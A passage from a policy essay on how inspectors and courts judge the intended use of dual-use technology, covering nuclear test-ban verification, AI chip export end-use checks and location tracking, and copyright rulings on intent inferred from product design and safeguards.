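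Refusing inspection was therefore much weaker evidence than it seemed, because a government with no weapons also had a strong reason to refuse. A security firm that won't open its logs is in a similar position, though less is at stake. However, Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. Inspectors who had seen everything could have correctly reported that it had no banned weapons, but a reader would have been wrong to conclude that its intentions were peaceful.

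### Testing the measurement before the agreement

States also disagree about how good the evidence has to be. In early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, distant instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on lessons from arms control for AI, points out that no technical expert had calculated either number. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government would accept. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

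The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited underground nuclear tests of more than 150 kilotons. As the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) explains, the United States and the Soviet Union had to agree on a verification system before they could ratify it. For years they disagreed about how to measure an explosion, so they could not agree whether a given test had broken the limit.

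In 1987, specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats and decided to try out the measurements together. Under the Joint Verification Experiment, which their governments signed in 1988, each country set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site, in Nevada and at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how both sides took measurements on site so that experts could compare the accuracy of their methods.

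The experiment also let scientists check methods that work from a distance. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, used two kinds of seismic wave and calibration curves from earlier work to estimate the size of the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons. The two governments then negotiated detailed verification protocols, and van der Vink and Paine record that the US Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990, sixteen years after it was signed.

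The thaw in relations under Mikhail Gorbachev surely helped too. But the experiment turned an argument about whether the other side was cheating into one about how accurate an instrument was, which scientists from both countries could settle together.

Researchers could run a similar test of how well inspectors judge the purpose of AI systems with safeguards, although purpose, unlike the size of an explosion, isn't a physical quantity. Suppose one team builds 20 agents for defending networks and another builds 20 for attacking them, all with logs, kill switches and self-evaluation layers. Inspectors then examine all 40 without knowing which are which. If they clear 18 of the defensive agents and 17 of the offensive ones, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and their approval is almost no evidence of a defensive purpose. If they clear 18 defensive agents and 6 offensive ones, the ratio is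 3, and approval would lower a 10% chance that a system is malign to about 3.6%.

A trial like this would give the first real estimate of a number that is only assumed in the earlier table of invented figures. It would probably overstate how well inspectors perform, because volunteers playing criminals have less reason than real criminals to work on their disguise. A reliable figure would also require a much larger trial.

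### Counting chips

The pessimistic forecast for AI looks less certain if an agreement covers only the largest projects. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) considered rules for training AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and compared the likely obstacles to verifying them with those that nuclear inspectors had already overcome.

Several comparisons with nuclear arms control are encouraging. States may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all of them have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities, and the two superpowers even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres need not cost more than states already accept for nuclear inspections. Large computing sites also take up a lot of space and use a lot of power, and inspectors can count the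 chips inside.

The nuclear record is fairly good too. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest systems for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, for limiting American and Soviet arsenals, or for detecting tests. But those systems faced only a few known attempts at serious violations. An earlier IAEA system focused on the facilities that states had declared, and it repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb before 1991 despite regular inspections, and governments then gave inspectors much greater powers.

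Baker's optimism depends on preparation. Engineers would have to develop ways to check chips without exposing the data and software on them, at an acceptable price. States would also need to start with a limited verification system that they could expand when they had the political will. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and the superpowers inspected each other's medium-range missiles before they allowed inspections of their long-range ones.

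Daley accepts that training runs are reasonable to monitor, because a large one needs chips, power and coordination and leaves evidence before the model is finished. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every run above a certain size, but objects that better monitoring also enables better spying. Even reports containing only totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps in them could show how often its chips break down. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and power use, the reports might reveal a country's plans. States also have to worry about what a rival's future AI will be able to extract from records they hand over today.

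Fear of spying can lead a state to share less, which leaves its rival more uncertain. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital then cite this uncertainty to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, a better monitoring instrument raises the chance of detecting cheating, but it may also raise the value of what the monitor learns by accident. If the second effect is larger, better monitoring makes agreement harder.

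Daley proposes designing the monitoring to separate the finding on compliance from all other information, and to let the inspected state check what the monitors collected and kept. Nobody has shown that this would work against a determined government. Daley also recommends joint tests of what each method detects and what it leaks, in much shorter cycles than the two decades scientists spent preparing the monitoring system for the later comprehensive test ban. The scheme assumes that both countries want a warning more than a lead, which may not be true of the country that is ahead.

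I think the two positions are closer than they first appear, since Baker also makes privacy-preserving methods a condition of success.

 

Neither method would establish what the computing is for. Nuclear inspectors can learn something about purpose by counting material, because a bomb needs a certain amount (the IAEA uses a figure of eight kilograms of plutonium) and plutonium in a civilian store is not in a warhead. Counting chips is less informative, because the same cluster can be used to design medicines and then to train a targeting system without any chip leaving its rack. The finished model can then be copied out of the building without changing the count.

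Computing power is also an imperfect guide to capability. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less of it, and a model can become more capable without another training run by using more computing power when it answers. Daley therefore treats a large training run as a warning sign. A government that learned of one in a rival's data centre would know that something important was under way, but would still need documents, witnesses or the model itself to find out whether it was built to tutor schoolchildren or plan air strikes.

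## How well do export-control checks establish end use?

When a foreign buyer orders equipment that would suit a hospital or an army equally well, the buyer will describe a peaceful use either way, so export officials cannot rely on the description alone. The American government therefore sometimes conducts an end-use check, which is a visit before or after export to find out whether the declared user has the goods and is using them as declared.

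### From the buyer's promise to a rating

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses. A server full of AI chips, ordered by a company in Southeast Asia, might go through these steps:

1. The buyer states in writing who will use the server, where, and for what. Lying to the American government is a crime, so this is slightly better than cheap talk, but a buyer beyond the reach of American police may not care.
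2. Before deciding on the licence, BIS can order a pre-licence check, in which an official visits the buyer to see whether it is a real business that could plausibly use the server.
3. After the server arrives, BIS can order a post-shipment verification. An officer, usually based at an American embassy, visits to confirm that the buyer still has the server and is using it as intended.
4. The officer recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor in the United States makes the final decision.

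The Commerce Department has an inspector general, an internal watchdog that audits its work. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), published in May, gives the results of 676 checks on goods that might have been on their way to Russia or Belarus:

| Rating | Meaning | Checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
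| Favourable | The user is complying fully with the licence and the export rules | 544 |
| Unfavourable | There are signs of diversion, unauthorised use or another violation | 38 |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company would not cooperate or nobody could find it | 94 |

An unverified rating is ambiguous, as Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors was, but some of the 94 cases look suspicious. One company ignored the request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the recipient of the goods was supposed to be. The officer recommended adding it to a public list of unverified companies, which would have increased scrutiny of its later orders, but nobody nominated it for the list.

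A favourable rating can also rest on thin evidence. Supervisors rely on a summary of the officer's trip and sometimes don't see the photographs or shipping papers. The auditors examined 157 checks and found that 111 had no supporting records in the bureau's case system. Staff later produced documents for 79 of these. They found nothing for seven, not even the trip summary, so nobody can now confirm whether the officers judged those seven correctly.

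The State Department runs a similar programme, called Blue Lantern, for military equipment that American companies sell abroad. It uses "unfavourable" more broadly than the Commerce Department does, including when a buyer refuses to cooperate or nobody can confirm that the goods arrived. In many years it has rated about a fifth or more of its completed checks unfavourable. The Commerce Department rated only 38 out of 676 unfavourable, but adding its unverified cases brings the total to 132, or 20%. Neither figure is an estimate of how many exports are diverted, because both departments pick shipments that already look risky.

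In one respect, end use is easier to establish in Blue Lantern checks than in checks on computer chips. A missile component has few uses, so an official who finds out who has it has learned most of what there is to know about its purpose, whereas a chip's purpose can remain unclear even when its holder is known.

### How many shipments get a visit

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year ending September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-licence checks. The bureau processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, so it visited a buyer in advance roughly once for every 560 applications. The other 1,786 checks took place after the goods had left, when a bad result can lead to a prosecution or block the next order but can't stop the shipment.

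Few exports to China and Hong Kong are checked after shipment. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment verifications for 9.35 million exports there between fiscal 2020 and 2024, or about one for every 14,600 exports.

Staff had left 99 of the 642 checks open, some for years, and had never carried out 23 of these. The 23 covered goods worth only about $1.75 million, but the bureau had singled them out as worth checking. For most of the other 76, staff had made the visit but had not recorded a final rating on time. In 13 of the 76 cases, staff failed to put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on an internal watch list, so the bureau could have considered new orders from those companies without the extra screening that the list triggers. Managers learned about the backlog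 from the auditors. BIS accepted the audit's two recommendations, to track checks from start to finish and to report their status to the official in charge of enforcement.

A buyer who fails a check loses little if nobody acts on the result, so the check is a weaker deterrent. Reading a log late weakens deterrence in the same way.

### What would it take to deter a smuggler?

A simple inspection game shows how hard it is to deter diversion with so few checks. Suppose a buyer gains *G* by secretly passing on a shipment and loses *F* if an inspector catches it. Inspectors choose shipments at random, each with probability *p*, and always recognise a diversion when they visit. The buyer will stay honest if

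*p* × *F* ≥ *G*, or equivalently *F* ≥ *G*/*p*.

In fiscal 2024, BIS selected 174 of about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong for end-use checks, or 0.0097%. At that rate, the penalty needed to deter a buyer is about 10,000 times the expected gain, which is more than $10 billion for a gain of $1 million.

American law allows nothing like this. For a large export, the maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction. In February 2026, BIS imposed the maximum, $252 million, on Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. If a smuggler's profit is a fifth of a shipment's value, the maximum is ten times the profit. Prison is harder to express in money. A 20-year sentence would deter many people that a fine would not, but only if they thought they could actually receive it.

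Real checks are targeted, so the calculation is only an illustration. Most exports to China are ordinary goods, and analysts look for suspicious ones in shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports. Suppose they could narrow the search to a group of shipments that included all the diverted ones, then choose 174 of that group at random:

| Shipments in the group | Chance that a diverted one gets a visit | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain | Penalty needed if half of visits miss the diversion |
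| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1.79 million | 0.0097% | About 10,300 | About 20,500 |
| 10,000 | 1.7% | 57 | 115 |
| 1,000 | 17.4% | 6 | 11 |

Good targeting could therefore deter smugglers far more than doubling the number of inspectors would. A smuggler's chance of being checked also rises with each diverted shipment. Even if checks are purely random, someone who diverts 1,000 shipments has about a 9% chance of having at least one visited by an inspector.

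Nobody knows which row of the table is most accurate. The May audit found that the analysts searched millions of records largely by hand, and that none prepared a risk assessment for their region. One looked at exports from the past 12 months, while another went back up to five years. Most of those interviewed did not know about or use BIS's main guide to choosing targets. A senior official compared the work to "finding a needle in a haystack". The auditors concluded that BIS has no real way to measure how much its checks improve compliance.

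### The dummy servers

The table's last column is based on the assumption that an inspector can check on a diverted shipment and notice nothing wrong. American prosecutors describe how people tried to arrange this in a case involving Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds AI servers.

The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes an indictment, unsealed in March 2026, of Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro; Steven Chang, who ran its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The indictment alleges that they had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that the company then had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China without a licence. Servers worth at least $510 million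 allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

False paperwork naming the Southeast Asian company as the end user persuaded Super Micro to approve the orders. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replica servers where the real ones were supposed to be, to deceive the compliance staff who came to check. The staff counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The indictment also describes one auditor as away at the time, staying with a buyer in the region.

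Some of the same dummies were allegedly used again in a Commerce Department inspection. On 18 December 2025, the day before the inspection, a security camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them. Prosecutors say Sun then posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the inspector's questions.

AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. His plea agreement requires him to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask, and his sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which has cut ties with all three men.

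If the allegations are true, the inspections were cheap to defeat. Assuming an invented figure of $2,000 per dummy, two thousand dummies would cost $4 million, less than 1% of the value of the servers allegedly diverted in those few weeks, and the buyer could reuse them for the second inspection. In Spence's terms, passing an inspection cost the dishonest buyer only slightly more than it would have cost an honest one, so inspectors could not use a pass to distinguish between them.

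The warehouse was also a clever choice. An inspector would expect the machines in a working data centre to be in use, but would not expect servers in storage to be switched on. This inspector had only boxes, labels and somebody's explanation to go by, and could not judge whether anyone was using the servers "as intended".

The inspection would have been much harder to fake if the inspector had asked to connect even one server to a power supply, which would have exposed a warehouse full of dummies. Even if only a tenth of the servers had been fake, testing 20 at random would have had an 88% chance of finding at least one. The inspector would need to choose which servers to test, because a careful smuggler would keep a few real ones to show.

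Checks also work better when they are a surprise. Sun allegedly had time to prepare because the buyer knew inspectors were coming. BIS routinely notifies foreign governments or companies before a visit, and it often has little choice because its officers have no right to enter buildings in other countries.

Other alleged smugglers avoided end-use checks altogether. EconoTimes describes five American prosecutions with a total of 14 defendants. In a Florida case, prosecutors say that the buyer of chips bound for China was an estate agency that had never completed a property deal. A visit would probably have raised questions about why the agency wanted the chips. In a Los Angeles case, the paperwork listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination. Exports to those countries didn't require a licence at the time, so there was no application to prompt a check before the chips left.

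### Finding a chip by timing its answers

Location tracking would let the chip supply part of the evidence. Chinese regulators treated this idea as a threat in the dispute over Nvidia's H20. It appeals to American officials because a dummy server can't answer a message sent to the chip.

Nothing travels faster than light, so a prompt reply must have come from nearby. A trusted computer, say in Singapore, sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and they have to go both ways, so each millisecond of delay allows the chip to be at most 100 kilometres away. (A cautious verifier would allow 150, in case part of the route uses radio, which is faster.)

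If the reply takes 3 milliseconds, the chip is within about 300 kilometres of Singapore. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. The chip's operator can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so they can make the chip seem further away than it is but not closer. Using several trusted computers in different places can narrow down the location, since the chip has to be within the maximum distance implied by each reply time.

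The method has limits:

- Real signals take indirect routes and wait in queues. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives an estimate from CSET that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best. A delay of only a third of a millisecond accounts for that much distance. Parts of Singapore and the Malaysian state of Johor are closer together than this, so timing alone might not reveal which country a chip is in.
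- A slow network can make an honest customer's chip look too far away, so a late reply is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove smuggling.
- Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could put it in a computer near Singapore and answer from there while the chip worked in China. Nvidia itself accepts that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere it is allowed to be.

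The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have some means of detecting diversion. Timed signals are one option, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections of the buyer's premises and statements from companies as others. These would provide evidence of very different quality. The Super Micro defendants allegedly staged inspections and forged the same sort of document as a company statement.

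In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose among the options, and that it calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, points out that owners can move incriminating objects before an expected inspection. The Super Micro case suggests they can also bring in reassuring ones. The committee's version would give the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and would call only for techniques already feasible at enactment.

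The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the bill's tracking requirements are feasible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

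Supporters hope to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a report that the Senate Banking Committee's chairman had for the first time signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China.

On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. It draws on server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

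Nvidia launched Fleet Intelligence in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI counts about 200 times as many leading AI chips from all makers. Voltgrid News reports that the signed reports the tool relies on work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chip. Two of the three chip models named in the Super Micro indictment, the H100 and H200, are older. Nvidia has not given a starting date or said what will happen to customers who refuse.

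Because the tool will be compulsory for these neoclouds, installing it will reveal little about their plans. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia, says in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) that if promising to use it helped get orders approved, "by all means, we're going to do it". A smuggler could make the same promise, so whether the requirement separates honest buyers from smugglers depends on what happens when a chip stops responding or responds late, and on how quickly someone follows up. The backlog that the auditors found at BIS suggests follow-up could be slow.

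### The right building and the wrong customer

Even if every chip is where its owner declared it to be, someone in another country can still rent it over the internet. A server that an inspector finds in a Malaysian data centre, switched on and with the correct serial number, may be training a model for a laboratory in Beijing. Location tracking would not reveal this, and an end-use check might not either, since the data centre is renting out computing power, as it said it would.

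Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US officials are investigating. It supplies computing power to Chinese companies from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia. The authorities also suspect it of diverting chips to China, but it would not need to smuggle any to provide the computing power. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, told Congress that controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access. The House has passed his bill to extend the controls to cover it.

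The Commerce Department first tried to control who could use certain chips remotely in a rule that otherwise made it easier to sell them. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended its presumption against licensing chips such as Nvidia's H200 for China and began to consider applications one at a time. To qualify, an exporter has to do the following, among other things:

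- confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use, and that no military user will get remote access to them;
- obtain a description of how the buyer screens its own customers, and give it to BIS;
- list any intended remote users who are based in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies are;
- verify that a buyer who rents out the chips will not pass the weights of models trained on them to users it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.

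The rule requires much stronger evidence of a chip's performance than of its intended use. An independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. As evidence of intended use, BIS receives a certificate, a list of names and a description of the buyer's procedures. The bureau promises to routinely confirm the relevant parts of this information by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but no laboratory can test whether a customer will use a model for medical or military purposes.

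In November the department went further with a rule meant to stop people from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients, explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. These companies include subsidiaries elsewhere whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries.

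"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. Data centres that work together as a single system count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading a customer across several buildings. The rule also applies if the owner changes the chips' purpose after the original export. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

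The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is based in the United States. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. An exporter filing the paperwork from the Los Angeles case would now have to apply for a licence, so BIS could check the buyer first. The rule also burdens honest buyers. Rudometkin complained that customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance", and worried about "vilifying an entire region".

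How well these checks establish end use depends largely on what the exporter knows. A neocloud can ask for company documents and look up a customer's owners, but a Chinese laboratory could rent chips through a company in a third country owned by its friends rather than its shareholders. The neocloud might not know, and it has a commercial reason not to ask many questions. Payment records might reveal the arrangement, as might a new customer with no staff renting 2,000 chips for three months. Like the estate agency's purchase of AI chips, these are clues that someone has to look for.

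Even accurate screening establishes who the customer is but not what the chips are for. The November rule uses the location of a company's headquarters as a proxy for its plans. It would cover a Chinese company that wanted 1,000 chips to design cancer drugs, but not a company from a country not under embargo that rented the same chips to train a targeting program. The proxy may be sensible if a government wants to slow China's progress in AI as a whole, because what any one Chinese company does with the chips then matters less.

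## How do courts and regulators infer intended use from design?

Officials often have to judge purpose from crude evidence. For example, they may use the location of a company's headquarters to predict what it will do with a chip. Product regulators, export officials and copyright judges have all developed tests for this, which differ mainly in how much weight they give the maker's own description.

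### The provider's own words

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on the provider's description of a system. Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales materials, promotional statements and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Many of the Act's duties depend on the intended purpose. For example, a model is part of a high-risk system if its provider sells it for ranking job applicants, but not if the provider sells it for ranking recipes.

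High-risk systems must have two of the safeguards that vendors like to point to. Article 12 requires that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee, with a "stop" button or similar way to halt the system safely.

Because both are compulsory, courts and regulators will learn little about a provider's plans from their presence and more from their absence. A provider without them must either be breaking the law or believe that its product isn't high-risk.

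A company that gives regulators misleading information in reply to a request can face a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €20 million. The penalty makes a written statement of purpose more credible than a statement that carries no penalty if false, but only if regulators can discover a lie and collect the fine.

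The definition also makes it harder for providers to describe a system's purpose differently to different audiences. If the manual describes a face-recognition tool as a research product but a sales brochure offers it to police forces, regulators can use the brochure. The definition is harder to apply to a purpose the provider never states. The Act partly compensates by requiring providers of high-risk systems to address reasonably foreseeable misuse. A customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk also takes on the provider's duties. These rules assign responsibility for the risk but don't establish what anyone originally intended.

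The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply yet. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act doesn't cover systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it can't be used to judge an army's intentions.

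### Looking past the label

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the maker's description less weight. A product generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, so a company could avoid much regulation by denying that intention. The FDA's regulation on intended use therefore refers to "objective intent", which officials can infer from the company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale.

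In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, whose fitness wristband had a feature that estimated blood pressure. WHOOP called this a wellness feature. The FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the function itself was evidence of a medical purpose. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance to let some such features count as wellness products. The purpose regulators infer from a design can therefore depend on official policy as well as on engineering.

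Since 2021, however, the FDA's regulation has stated that a company does not intend an unapproved use of an approved device merely because it knows that doctors use the device that way.

An official who applied the same approach to the defence agent and the intrusion agent would learn most from how each was sold. A seller who advertises on a criminal forum, accepts only cryptocurrency and helps customers avoid detection reveals a good deal about the product's purpose.

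### "Specially designed"

American export rules use the phrase "specially designed" to decide whether many items need the same controls as the weapons and other sensitive goods they resemble or fit into. The definition, in force since 2013, works in two stages:

1. It catches an item if development gave it the properties responsible for the performance or function that the rules control. It also catches a part, accessory or piece of software for use in or with a controlled item.
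2. It then releases some of the parts, accessories and software it has caught. Ordinary screws and wires go free, as do parts equivalent to ones already in uncontrolled products. So do parts that the maker developed for general use, or knowingly developed for both controlled and uncontrolled products.

A company can use the releases that depend on the maker's intent only if it has documents from the time of development, such as design concepts, marketing plans, patent applications or contracts.

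Such documents are better evidence than a safeguard that a company adds just before an inspection, because to fake them convincingly the company would need to have planned the deception years earlier or forge records that suppliers and customers could contradict. The security firm could keep its early design notes and its first clients' contracts as similar evidence.

The test sorts goods by how closely their development was tied to a controlled use, which officials can investigate, not by whether the developer had good intentions. A company that knowingly develops a sensor for both missiles and weather stations may therefore qualify for a release even though it intends to sell to the missile maker.

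### Grokster's missing filter

The most useful case on what a missing safeguard shows about intent comes from American copyright law. In 1984 the US Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for copyright infringement by people who used its Betamax video recorder. Sony knew that some users would infringe, but the Court would not infer a guilty purpose from the sale of a machine capable of substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later.

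Grokster and StreamCast tried the same defence two decades later. They gave away software that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. An earlier service, Napster, had kept a central index of files, and courts had held that it could use the index to find and block infringing ones. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, explains that the newer companies tried to avoid Napster's fate by doing without a central index, so they did not know which files people were copying at any moment.

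The film and music companies that sued Grokster and StreamCast commissioned a statistician, who found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted. Users had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software. A federal appeals court still ruled for the two defendants because the software also had lawful uses and they did not know of particular infringements.

The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). The Court explained, in an opinion reproduced by the UN's intellectual property agency (WIPO), that the Betamax decision prevents courts from presuming a guilty purpose solely from the design or sale of a product with substantial lawful uses, but does not require them to ignore other evidence. A company that distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement.

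The justices drew attention to three kinds of evidence:

- **Customers.** Both companies pursued former Napster users. A StreamCast executive wrote of being ready to "capture the flood" of 32 million people when Napster closed. The Court considered draft advertisements relevant even if StreamCast never published them, because they revealed what it wanted.
- **Filters.** Neither company tried to develop tools to reduce infringement. Grokster apparently emailed warnings to some users but never blocked anyone. StreamCast turned down another company's offer to help monitor infringement, and blocked the internet addresses of organisations it suspected of monitoring its network.
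- **Revenue.** Both companies sold advertising that users saw while the software was running, so they earned more when people used it more, and most of that use was infringing.

The Court wrote that the lack of filters "underscores" the companies' intentional support for infringement. In a footnote, however, it added that without other evidence of intent, a court could not hold the maker of a product with substantial lawful uses liable for failing to take steps against infringement. Otherwise, Sony could have lost the Betamax case simply for selling a recorder that didn't detect copyrighted programmes.

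StreamCast's other conduct is stronger evidence of its intent than the missing filter. A company might not build a filter because it lacks money or skill, but StreamCast refused help and acted against people who were watching for infringement. If nearly nine-tenths of the files were copyrighted, an effective filter would also have hurt its business by removing most of what attracted users and advertisers. A log or an operator's kill switch is different because a malicious builder can use it for its own ends.

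### Cox's weak safeguard

The Supreme Court returned to the subject on 25 March 2026 in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices in two years about customers allegedly sharing music illegally. Cox had a 13-step policy that began with polite warnings and ended with disconnection. Ochoa reports that Cox disconnected 32 customers for repeated infringement over the same period, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion.

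All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Seven of them held that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement, for example by promoting it, or offered a service "tailored to" infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is not enough.

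*Cox* does not overrule *Grokster*, and it repeats the warning in *Grokster*'s footnote. A missing filter can therefore still support a case that already has evidence of encouragement, but *Cox* makes it harder to base a case on a company's failure to act. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) advises that copyright owners can still use product design, marketing and internal messages to show that a company encouraged infringement.

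The majority also counted Cox's warnings, suspensions and disconnections as evidence that it had not encouraged infringement. This gave a weak safeguard too much weight, because a provider that was happy to profit from infringement could also send warnings and disconnect an average of 16 people a year, as Cox did. But Cox didn't need the policy to win, since nobody had shown that it promoted infringement and ordinary internet access has many lawful uses.

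Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but objected to limiting proof of intent to two methods. She wanted to leave room for aiding and abetting, which requires an intention to help someone commit a wrong. She also warned that internet providers were no longer realistically likely to be held liable for users' infringement, whether or not they tried to prevent it. If she is right, providers have less legal reason to keep safeguards against infringement. Any safeguards that remain might then be slightly better evidence of what a provider wants, because fewer companies would have them just to satisfy a court.

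Lower courts have started to distinguish some cases from *Cox*. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes a photographer's claim that Twitter, now X, ignored more than 100 requests to remove images. The judge let the case continue, noting that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The article also describes a claim by authors that Nvidia supplied scripts for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books. Nvidia argued that its toolkit for building language models had many lawful uses, but the judge considered the scripts separately and found it plausible that they had none. Both judges assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so neither ruling establishes that a company did anything wrong.

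The Nvidia ruling suggests that an inspector could examine the modules of a general-purpose AI agent separately. An agent that searches networks for weaknesses has obvious lawful uses, but a module that writes ransom notes to the networks' owners has hardly any.

### Guardrails as evidence against the builder

A safeguard can also hurt its builder in court. Music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics that its Claude models gave to users. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that in October 2025 a judge allowed their claim of contributory infringement to proceed, partly because of the guardrails Anthropic had added to limit such answers. The publishers argued that building the guardrails showed Anthropic was aware of the problem, according to Complete Music Update's *Anthropic's own guardrails revive full copyright lawsuit from litigious music publishers*.

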